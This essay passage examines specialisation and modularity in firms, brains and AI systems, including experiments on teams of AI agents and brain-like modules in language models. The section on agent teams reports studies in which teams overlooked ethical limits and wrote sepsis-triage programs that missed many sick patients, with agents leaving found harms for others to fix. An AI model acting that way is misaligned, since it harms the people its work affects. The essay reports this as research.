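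These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the cost per worker rose with the square of the team's size (β = 2), halving λ from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise the best team only from 9 workers to 14, and output from about 2.2 to 2.8. The model also assumes that work can be divided endlessly, but pin-making had about eighteen steps. Unlike a new worker, who adds labour to the team, a new module needs hardware to run on. A machine with room for only 2,500 modules would still benefit from easier communication, but its output per module would reach 37.5 rather than 50.

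A more serious problem is that θ might not stay the same. In Becker and Murphy's model, θ measures the return on time spent learning a skill. If machines can copy skills instead of learning them, that return matters less and specialising has less of an advantage. With λ at 0.005, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 would shrink the best team from 10,000 members to about 28. If θ were zero, a single generalist would do best. Machines might have both lower coordination costs and less to gain from dividing the work, and we can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

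Becker and Murphy argue, however, that people specialise more as the total amount of knowledge grows. They report that probably no more than 15 percent of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States more recently. A machine could hold far more knowledge than a doctor, but if its capacity is limited at all, growing knowledge would give it more reason to specialise too.

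### Minds without markets

The parts of a mind don't earn wages, own property or sign contracts. The blog post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* uses this fact to criticise economists who expect advanced AI to resemble a market. It argues that people need prices and contracts because they can't read each other's minds, they learn slowly, and they lose information when they pass on what they know. A unified AI could copy a skill from one part to another, so its parts would not need to trade with each other, just as the two halves of a brain don't.

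The post is right that trade is a poor model of what happens inside a mind, but labour can be divided without trade. The man who drew out the wire in Smith's factory did not sell it to the man who straightened it. Becker and Murphy point out that rules, rather than contracts, coordinate the specialists within a firm. They also discuss honeybees, which divide their work by age without wages or prices, though less so in smaller colonies. A firm or a hive is therefore a better comparison for a mind than a market.

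Some of the costs in Becker and Murphy's list disappear when the parts have no separate interests. A module for colour vision doesn't shirk or hold out for a larger share. Problems of communication and error remain, because a part can still send its result late or in a form that another part can't use. Signals in a brain also take time to arrive and need wiring to carry them. Processing capacity is still scarce, since a processor that is busy with vision can't do arithmetic at the same moment. Any mind therefore needs some way to decide what to run, even if it doesn't use prices.

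Several commenters on the post doubted that AI systems could share skills so freely. A language model's context window, the text it can take in at once, is limited. The contents of one window can be copied into another only until the second is full. If copies of a model kept learning separately, their connections might change in incompatible ways, so a skill from one would not work in another. One commenter compared copied skills to software libraries, which are easy to copy but hard to integrate. The post's defender replied that a summary would usually be enough, and that a single machine could hold the experience needed for two jobs and switch between them.

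Another commenter thought that something like trade probably goes on in the brain, because its parts pursue different objectives. People do bargain with themselves, for example by promising themselves a rest after an hour's work. But this seems to be a conflict between a person's goals rather than between modules for colour and shape.

Specialisation may also have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. Critics of factory work have long objected that repeating one small task bores people and damages their health, and Smith feared that it made them stupid. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that these objections don't apply to algorithms, which they don't think people have a duty to protect. On that assumption, a designer could make a module as narrow as the work allows.

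Copies of an AI start with identical skills, but they could still specialise if they continued to learn after the copying. The workers in Becker and Murphy's model also start out identical, and become different by learning different tasks. Most current language models don't change their connections as they work, so two copies with different job titles differ only in the text they are given.

### Teams of AI agents

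An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. Developers now often combine several agents in a team, so researchers can measure coordination costs directly.

In 2025, Anthropic described one such team, built to answer research questions. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 split each question into parts and gave them to subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

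Much of this gain probably came from doing more work rather than from specialising. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. According to The Decoder, teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and ZenML reports that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Research also suits teams unusually well, since one agent can look up a company's board without waiting for another. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that teams do less well when the parts of a task depend closely on each other, as in coding.

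Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same budget to control for the amount of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In some teams, the agents worked independently until they pooled their answers at the end. In others, they debated with each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. A "turn" in the table below is one round of reasoning and response.

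| Organisation | Average success rate | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Debate between agents | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, the teams gained almost nothing from their extra turns, but results varied greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Agents could study a company's regulatory filings, news and operations separately and combine the results. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though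 looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. When one agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others usually made results worse. One exception was common office tasks, where debating agents did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time. If the pattern holds for newer and stronger models, dividing the work will help most on tasks that a single agent still does poorly.

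Becker and Murphy's assumption that coordination costs rise with the size of the team also has some support here. Kim and colleagues estimated that the total number of turns grows with the number of agents n as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns per agent doubles from about 8 to 16. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for reasoning. That may be too pessimistic, since one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents in their own test of team size.

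Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web programming projects. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. But a project's total token use kept rising as agents joined, so teams of eight did not complete projects with the fewest tokens, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the finished program. The low point at about eight agents is therefore different from Becker and Murphy's best team size, though it looks similar.

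Dividing a job can also change what a team tries to achieve. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole problem.

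Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model.

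The teams' programs missed more sick patients than those of single agents. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five when the job was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. The sepsis teams' programs also saved money by treating fewer patients, so the teams weren't simply less competent.

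Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for the tendency of people in groups to leave problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix a harm they had found. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. However, the AI model that classified the agents' behaviour knew how each run had turned out, which weakens the evidence. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

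Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The team still had nine agents, so the problems caused by dividing a job depend on how people organise the team as well as on its size.

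Like the modules of a mind, the agents in a team share a goal, divide a problem and have to combine their results. But unlike an edge detector in the visual cortex, each agent is a complete language model that could attempt the entire job, or decide that a problem is another agent's responsibility. A mind made of parts like edge detectors could still lack a part that checks the overall result.

Agents also have to summarise what they know in words, and they don't see each other's reasoning. Parts of a single network pass numbers to each other directly. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents which shared their internal activity directly might avoid much of the coordination overhead they measured. The overhead in these experiments is therefore probably larger than it would be for modules inside one machine.

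These experiments probably also understate the benefits of specialisation. The agents hadn't spent months practising one job, as Smith's nail-makers had, and most were copies of the same model with different instructions. The experiments therefore measured the overhead of coordinating agents that had never had a chance to specialise.

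## How many modules does the human brain have, and what limits the number?

The parts of the human brain have had millions of years of evolution and a lifetime of practice to specialise, so the brain should give some idea of how many modules one mind can use. But estimates run from a handful to thousands because researchers count different things.

Most counts of the brain's modules count parts of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. According to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, the cortex contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. These counts therefore leave out a lot of specialised machinery, such as the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

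### Counting areas of the cortex

Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann stained slices of cortex, examined them under a microscope and drew a border wherever the arrangement of cells changed. Yudkowsky puts the number of areas at 52 per hemisphere, which is the highest number on Brodmann's maps. But Brodmann skipped several numbers when he mapped the human brain, so his human map has fewer than 52 areas.

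Matthew Glasser and colleagues published a much more detailed map in 2016, based on averaged magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 210 healthy young adults. For each point on the cortex, they measured thickness, myelin content (myelin is the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), activity during various tasks, and which other points tended to be active at the same time.

*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* explains how researchers turned these measurements into borders between brain areas. They calculated how sharply each measure changed from one point to the next and looked for ridges, where the change was sharpest. They drew a provisional border where ridges from several measures overlapped, and neuroanatomists then compared the results with earlier research. This gave 180 areas per hemisphere. Earlier researchers had described 83 of them,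 according to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, and the other 97 were new.

Other maps divide the brain into different numbers of regions. *Understanding the impact of preprocessing pipelines on neuroimaging cortical surface analyses* uses three common maps, which divide the same hemisphere into 31, 74 or 180 regions. The first two are based on the brain's anatomy, such as its visible folds. Researchers have also grouped Glasser's areas into 12 networks, which *Heritability and cross-species comparisons of human cortical functional organization asymmetry* uses alongside the full map.

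An area is also not the same as a module. Two patches of cortex that differ in myelin could still do the same job, and a single area might contain two modules or only part of one.

### Counting jobs

Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), counts brain regions by what they respond to. Researchers scan a volunteer's brain, tracking blood flow, while the volunteer looks at faces and then at other objects. They find a patch of cortex that responds much more strongly to faces, then show the volunteer new pictures to check whether it responds as strongly to anything else. They repeat this for each person because the patch is in a slightly different place in every brain.

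In her review *Functional specificity in the human brain* (2010), Kanwisher described a handful of such regions, including ones for faces, places, bodies, written words and other people's thoughts. Researchers have since added others, but the list is still short. It is probably incomplete, because researchers using this method can find only the specialisations they think to test for.

Some abilities depend on broader networks. One network, in the frontal and temporal lobes, responds to both spoken and written language. Another responds when people think about what someone else believes. Predicting how objects will fall or roll involves regions that overlap with a more general network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including reasoning. If each of these networks counts as one module, the brain has only a few large modules besides those for the senses and movement.

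Evolutionary psychologists propose far larger numbers. Tooby and Cosmides suggested in 1995 that the mind contains hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms, such as modules for fear, tool use, friendship, child care and grammar. They start from a problem that our ancestors repeatedly faced, work out what a mechanism would need to solve it, and then test whether people behave as if they had one.

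Cosmides used a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers. They do much better when looking for someone who has taken a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cosmides took this as evidence of a module for detecting cheats. Critics replied that the two versions differ in other ways, for instance that one is about what people are allowed to do and the other is about facts.

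This method has no obvious stopping point. Avoiding snakes and avoiding spiders could count as one problem or two, and the number of modules depends on which. The method also starts from problems in the outside world, while Yudkowsky points out that many parts of a mind must serve the mind itself. He compares them to the heart, which a hunter needs even though it isn't specialised for hunting.

| What researchers count | How they tell one part from another | Approximate number |
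|---|---|---|
| Functionally specific regions | A strong response to one kind of thing | A handful in 2010, more since |
| Networks | Areas that tend to be active together | 12 |
| Anatomical regions | Mainly the brain's folds | 31 or 74 per hemisphere |
| Cortical areas | Sharp changes in several measurements at once | 180 per hemisphere |
| Evolved mechanisms | Problems that ancestors repeatedly faced | Hundreds or thousands |

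### Neural reuse

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, objects to the idea that each brain region has one job. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he argues that evolution and learning give existing regions new uses without removing their old ones. When he compared a large number of brain-imaging experiments, he found that a typical region was active in many kinds of task. He thinks abilities differ mostly in which regions work together.

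The region that responds to written words may be an example. *The visual word form area (VWFA)* (Chen, Wassermann and colleagues, 2019) places it in both the language and attention circuitry of the brain.

If Anderson is right, we can infer little about the number of abilities from the number of regions. Even if each ability used only two regions, 180 regions could form 16,110 different pairs. We could still call each combination a module, but many modules would then share parts, and damage to one region would impair several abilities.

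Some apparent reuse may come from blurred measurements. In 1861 Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and researchers still argue about whether the area named after him specialises in language. For *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned people and analysed each brain separately. They found one set of subregions that responds quite specifically to language, surrounded by another that responds to a wide range of tasks. Averaging many brains could easily make the two sets look like a single general-purpose region. This only partly answers Anderson, because the surrounding subregions do seem to be general.

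### Modules that brains learn

People aren't born with all their modules. Literate people, unlike illiterate people, have a brain region specialised for text, and it is in much the same place from one person to the next. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which young monkeys learned to tell human symbols apart and developed regions that responded to the symbols, also in predictable places.

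Gomez and colleagues (2019) scanned adults who had spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon, a video game with more than a hundred characters to recognise. These adults had a brain region that responded more strongly to Pokémon characters than to other pictures, and people who had not played the game lacked it. The game is too recent for natural selection to have produced this specialisation.

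Gomez and colleagues also argued, from the region's location, that the layout of the visual cortex determines where a learned region forms. Some parts of the visual cortex respond more to the centre of the visual field, and others to the edge. Players had looked at tiny characters on a small screen, so the images fell on the centre of the retina.

The layout exists very early in life. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, researchers estimated it from scans of two newborn monkeys, then mapped it directly about a year and a half later. Outside the primary visual cortex, the two maps differed by 2.2 degrees of visual angle on average. But the layout has exceptions. In *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*, Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied 27 people and found that a region that responds to limbs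 favours the edge of the visual field, even though it lies in cortex previously thought to favour the centre.

Adult brains change with training too, in ways that depend on what people learn to do. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) trained one group to recognise individual artificial objects called Ziggerins and another to sort the same objects into categories. Learning to recognise individuals increased activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus, the strip of cortex that contains the face area. This fits a suggestion that Yudkowsky takes from the psychologist Susan Carey, that the machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire other fine visual expertise.

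Striking evidence for learned modules comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries signals from the ear. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could see through this pathway, though less sharply than normal.

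Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, revisit many of the classic experiments on animals and patients and reject the idea that any piece of cortex can become any module if it gets the right input. In one of these experiments, described in *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm. They found that the cortex that used to respond to the arm now responded to the face. The change extended over 10 to 14 millimetres, when earlier work had suggested a limit of about two.

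Makin and Krakauer think the way researchers draw brain maps makes such changes look larger than they are. A map usually labels each patch of cortex with whatever excites it most. If a patch that responded mainly to the arm had always received weak signals from the face, losing the arm's signals would change its label from arm to face, even if it kept processing the face's signals much as before.

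This can't fully explain the ferrets, whose auditory cortex received an entirely new input. But it may already have been suited to finding patterns of that kind, and its map of line angles was less orderly than a normal one. Learning can clearly specialise a piece of cortex, but only within limits set by its existing wiring.

### How the number grows with brain size

A larger brain could have more modules or simply bigger ones. In practice, it tends to have both. Changizi and Shimojo (2005) collected data on mammals and found that the number of cortical areas, A, grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons in the cortex, N:

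A ∝ N^(1/2).

So a brain with four times as many neurons would have only twice as many areas, each with twice as many neurons. Changizi and Shimojo also expressed the rule in terms of grey matter volume, V. The number of neurons grows roughly as V^(2/3), so the number of areas grows as V^(1/3), the cube root of volume.

The square-root rule is only approximate. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* compares a macaque map of 129 areas with Glasser's human map of 180, and treats the slow increase as support for the rule. But the human cortex has more than nine times the surface area of the macaque cortex. If the number of neurons rose in the same proportion, the rule would predict three times as many areas in humans, or nearly 400. It would predict about 280 from another macaque map, which has 91 areas. The number of areas may grow more slowly than the rule implies, though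 these maps use different criteria and aren't strictly comparable.

New areas may arise when old ones split. Ferrante, Wei and Koulakov (2014), in *Statistical model of evolution of brain parcellation*, found that the sizes of brain areas in mice, macaques and humans follow a similar, roughly lognormal distribution, with many small areas and a few very large ones. They could account for this with a model in which areas split repeatedly, each with a probability that depends only on its size.

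Brains aren't the only networks that add new kinds of parts slowly. Changizi, McDannald and Widders (2002) studied electronic circuits, Lego sets, businesses, universities, ant colonies, organisms and nervous systems. In each case, larger networks had more types of component, and the number of types, C, was consistent with a power of the network's size:

C ∝ N^(1/d).

The number d reflects how much a network relies on combining existing types to get new functions. A network 100 times as large would have 10 times as many types if d were 2, but only about 2.5 times as many if d were 5.

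Changizi and colleagues found that d was much higher for organisms, ant colonies and nervous systems than for networks that people designed. This means that engineered systems gain new types of part more quickly than biological ones as they grow. An artificial mind might therefore gain modules faster than a brain does as it grows, but this wouldn't necessarily make it more capable. As Anderson's work on reuse also suggests, a system that combines its parts in more ways needs fewer kinds of them.

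### What keeps the number down

A brain has to fit inside a skull, and much of the space goes to wiring. If every neuron were wired to every other, doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple the number of connections. Larger brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the others.

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* works out how quickly the share falls. If each neuron has M connections and the cortex has N neurons, the chance that one neuron connects to another is about

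p = M/N.

The density of connections is about the same in small and large brains, but neurons are further apart in large ones. In primates, the density of neurons falls with cortex volume V as V^(−0.12), which makes p, the chance that two neurons connect, fall as V^(−0.76). So in a primate cortex ten times as large, p is about one sixth as high. In rodents, whose neurons spread out more as the brain grows, p falls only as V^(−0.26).

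As brains get larger, connectivity falls less between whole areas than between individual neurons. Karbowski, in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, found that the average connectivity between areas depends weakly on brain size, or not at all. Large brains can therefore keep their areas connected while leaving most pairs of neurons unconnected.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Ringo and colleagues (1994) conjectured that this is why the two hemispheres specialise. If a task needs many rapid exchanges, it is quicker to do all of it in one hemisphere than to keep sending signals between the two. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* describes a shift towards connections within a hemisphere as the cortex expanded, though it attributes the shift to limits on wiring.

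Energy is another constraint. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and long connections use more energy than short ones. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews experiments in which artificial neural networks trained to favour short connections tended to become modular. The energy used by wiring therefore limits how large a brain can grow, but it is also one of the reasons a brain has modules. A machine whose connections used little energy would have less pressure to develop them.

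Finally, evolution can't plan ahead. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary eye that needs five independent genes, each carried by 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the complete eye. Complex organs, including mental modules, therefore have to evolve through stages that are each useful on their own. But once modules exist, they make further evolution easier. As Salatiello explains, a mutation that affects only one module is less likely to damage everything else.

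### Which limits would a machine escape?

Machines don't have to fit inside a skull. Yudkowsky estimates that our ancestors took five million years to increase the capacity of the prefrontal cortex sixfold, relative to other primates. When he wrote, computing power doubled about every 18 months, so it grew sixfold in less than four years. Designers can also change several parts at once, including parts that would be useless on their own. However, Yudkowsky concedes that evolution has put far more work into the brain's simpler levels than any team of programmers could.

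Energy limits machines less tightly than brains. Salatiello cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used 1,287 megawatt hours of electricity, about 400 times the 3.15 megawatt hours a brain uses in 18 years. But machines have to get rid of the heat they produce. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg considered a solid ball of processors that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre and cools only by radiating heat from its surface. It would melt if its radius were more than about 29 centimetres. Pumped coolant allows larger machines, although the pipes take up space and increase the distance between processors.

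Machines also have a communication limit of their own. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures it with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step).

S is the number of steps that one part of a system can complete while a signal travels to it from a distant part. For a brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives S = 1. In principle, a neuron can therefore receive a signal from almost anywhere in the brain within about one step.

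A computer's signals travel much faster than the brain's, but its ticks are shorter by an even larger factor. At two billion ticks per second, light travels only 15 centimetres per tick, so a signal between two processors 30 metres apart in a data centre takes at least 200 ticks. Yudkowsky adds that S is greater than 1 even inside an ordinary computer, whereas Sandberg put it at 0.01 or less for a microprocessor. They probably differ because Sandberg considered only the chip, while Yudkowsky included the computer's memory, which the processor often has to wait for.

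The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a tick. Sandberg gives the Internet a value of only about 3, which implies a tick of roughly a millisecond. The ratio would be more than three million if a tick were a nanosecond, as in a processor.

A machine with a high S can still communicate quickly in absolute terms. A signal could cross those 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, ten thousand times faster than a signal crosses the brain in Sandberg's example. Sandberg calculates that a machine thinking at human speed could stretch over 30,000 kilometres before delays held it back. The limit applies to machines that use their full speed while keeping every part up to date with every other. With a tick of a nanosecond, such a machine could have a radius of only about 15 centimetres.

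Sandberg's answer to the problem is more modularity. He argues that in people, low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour quickly on their own, and slower, higher-level systems step in when necessary. A large machine could have many such levels, with fast groups of processors that report only occasionally to slower ones. Delays would therefore favour more modules, but they would also raise the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy describe whenever those modules had to work closely together.

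Yudkowsky suggests that designers could also change how each part works. A neuron can send only about 200 signals per second, so anything the brain does in a second must take fewer than 200 consecutive steps, with huge numbers of neurons working at once. The brain might, for example, recall a memory by comparing the present situation with everything it has stored. A computer can take billions of steps in a second, so it could use a long calculation to narrow down where the right memory is likely to be, without consulting every part of the system. Yudkowsky warns that such a machine might miss connections that seem obvious to people and would have to make up for it with longer chains of reasoning.

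## Do AI systems have modules, and can they make more?

Designers could in principle give a machine more modules than a brain has, but they don't design most parts of today's AI systems. Training adjusts all the connections in a neural network together, and nothing in the procedure requires different neurons to do different jobs. Any modules in an ordinary network formed during training, without anyone designing them.

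Small networks sometimes form modules. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, and it split into two subnetworks, one for each. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) searched language models using the kind of comparison that Kanwisher uses to find specialised brain regions. They found neurons that respond selectively to language and matter for language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

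### Brain-like modules in language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) describe both experiments and report a much broader one. They chose 46 tasks in four domains, each domain corresponding to a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test reasoning about the physical world, such as whether a rubber duck will float, and nine test reasoning about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers used six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, which are the numbers (mostly connection strengths) adjusted during training.

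They gave each model pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find out which neurons matter, they could have replaced one neuron's activity at a time with its value from the other question and checked whether the answer changed. With more than a million neurons in each model, that would take far too long. Instead they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect for all the neurons at once:

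attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × ∂L/∂z.

Here z₁ is the neuron's activity on the original question and z₂ is its activity on the alternative. L measures how much higher the model scores the original question's answer than the alternative's, and ∂L/∂z is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activity.

Suppose the model has to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is". One neuron has an activity of 3 when the sentence has "keys" and 1 when it has "key", and each extra unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron's attribution is zero if it is equally active for both nouns or has no influence on the verb.

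For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared roughly 6%. The domains are therefore distinct, but they still overlap far more than random lists of this length, which would share only about 0.1%.

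Attribution patching only estimates what a neuron does, so the researchers also tested the neurons by ablation. While the model did one task, they replaced the activity of the top neurons for a different task with the values those neurons would have had on the first task's alternative question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

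| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Neurologists look for this kind of selective damage in patients. In one demonstration, a model had to explain what happens to a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language neurons switched off, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Switching off its physical reasoning neurons instead left its English good but its conclusions wrong.

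The overlap might reflect vocabulary, since physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that represents the meanings of words but can't do most of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 answered both questions in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but less than 10% in each kind of reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both questions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

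The control makes it unlikely that vocabulary alone produces the pattern, but it doesn't show that modules make a model better at reasoning. Attribution patching identifies the neurons that contribute to a correct answer, so it can identify few in a model that can't produce one.

Han and colleagues suggest that the modules form because they reduce interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to parse the sentence, work out a suspect's motive and consider the path of a bullet, all at once. If the same neurons carried all three kinds of information, the signals could get mixed up. Shared neurons could also lead to negative transfer during training, so that improving arithmetic damaged grammar. Saving energy is one explanation for modules in brains, but it can't be the reason here, because training does not penalise a language model for using more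 neurons.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Salatiello describes simulations that suggest another possible cause: networks became modular when their goals kept changing but the smaller problems within those goals stayed the same. Such a network can keep its parts and change how it combines them. Language models also face many different problems made from familiar pieces, so both explanations could be right.

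The size of the effects depends a good deal on how they are measured. The ablations in the table fed neurons misleading values, which push the model towards a wrong answer. When the researchers instead replaced the neurons' activity with its average in one of the models, the fall within formal reasoning was 8 points instead of 33, and within physical reasoning 2 points instead of 15. The separation also depends on looking at a tiny fraction of neurons. In a larger group, the top 5% for each task, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Most of the network therefore seems much less specialised than its most important neurons. The ablation result for social reasoning, taken on its own, was not statistically significant.

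Han and colleagues' experiment shows that language models have modules like some of the brain's, but not that they have more modules than people do. The main limitation is that the researchers took their four domains from neuroscience. They also had an algorithm sort the tasks by shared neurons without giving it the domains, and its groups matched the domains fairly well. But they had set it to make four groups, so it could not have found a fifth module, or a hundred small ones with no counterpart in the brain.

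### Modules that share neurons

Counting specialised neurons could also miss modules. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activity and another depends on the difference between them. Removing either neuron would harm both tasks. But an experimenter could erase the sum and leave the difference untouched, which would harm only the first task. Mathematicians call the sum and the difference directions, or subspaces, in the network's activity.

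Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found modules of this kind. They trained small networks on 11 tasks from psychology experiments and concentrated on two with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. One type of network used largely separate neurons for the two tasks. In another type, which differed only in the rule that each neuron applies to its total input, most neurons took part in both. Removing neurons from the second type could not impair one task without impairing the other, but removing subspaces could.

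Larger models gave similar results. In image models, the researchers separated what a picture shows from its artistic style, and in language models they separated grammar from meaning, though overlapping sets of neurons carried both. They tested this by checking which other pictures or sentences were most similar in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than ablation. They also had to choose the two functions in advance, so the method can confirm a suspected module but can't count the modules in a network.

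Other neurons seem to belong to no module, or to all of them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were strongly active whatever a model was doing. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they found 90, or 0.0072% of the total. Switching these off reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and problems in several languages, while switching off 90 random neurons made little difference. Fixing the 90 at their average activity also reduced every score to zero, so they do more than supply a constant background signal.

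Ji and colleagues call these "keystone neurons". Like a power supply, they do no particular job, but everything stops without them. Han and colleagues' method could easily overlook them, because it picks out neurons whose activity differs between two versions of a question. A network can have specialised parts and still depend on a small general one.

### How a mixture of experts works

Some networks do have separate parts by design. In a mixture of experts, many of the layers contain a set of small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, built a typical example with 128 experts in each such layer. A token goes through the layer as follows:

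1. The token arrives as a long list of numbers, which represents the token and its context.
2. A small component called the router combines these numbers to give each expert a score, and converts the scores into proportions that add up to one.
3. The layer runs only the experts with the highest proportions and skips the rest.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's proportion and adds the results together. One further expert, which runs for every token, adds its own output.
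5. The model adds the total to the token's list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

In symbols, the output for a token x is

y = Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ(x) + S(x),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, pᵢ is the proportion for expert i, Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output and S(x) is the output of the shared expert. If the router gave four experts proportions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer used two at a time, it would add half of the first expert's output to three tenths of the second's.

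Designers don't assign subjects to the experts, which start with random connections and learn along with the router. An extra term in training rewards the network for spreading tokens evenly, because otherwise the router might send them all to a few experts. The design is meant to save computation. Wang, Bhagia and Min's model has 14 billion parameters but uses one billion of them for each token.

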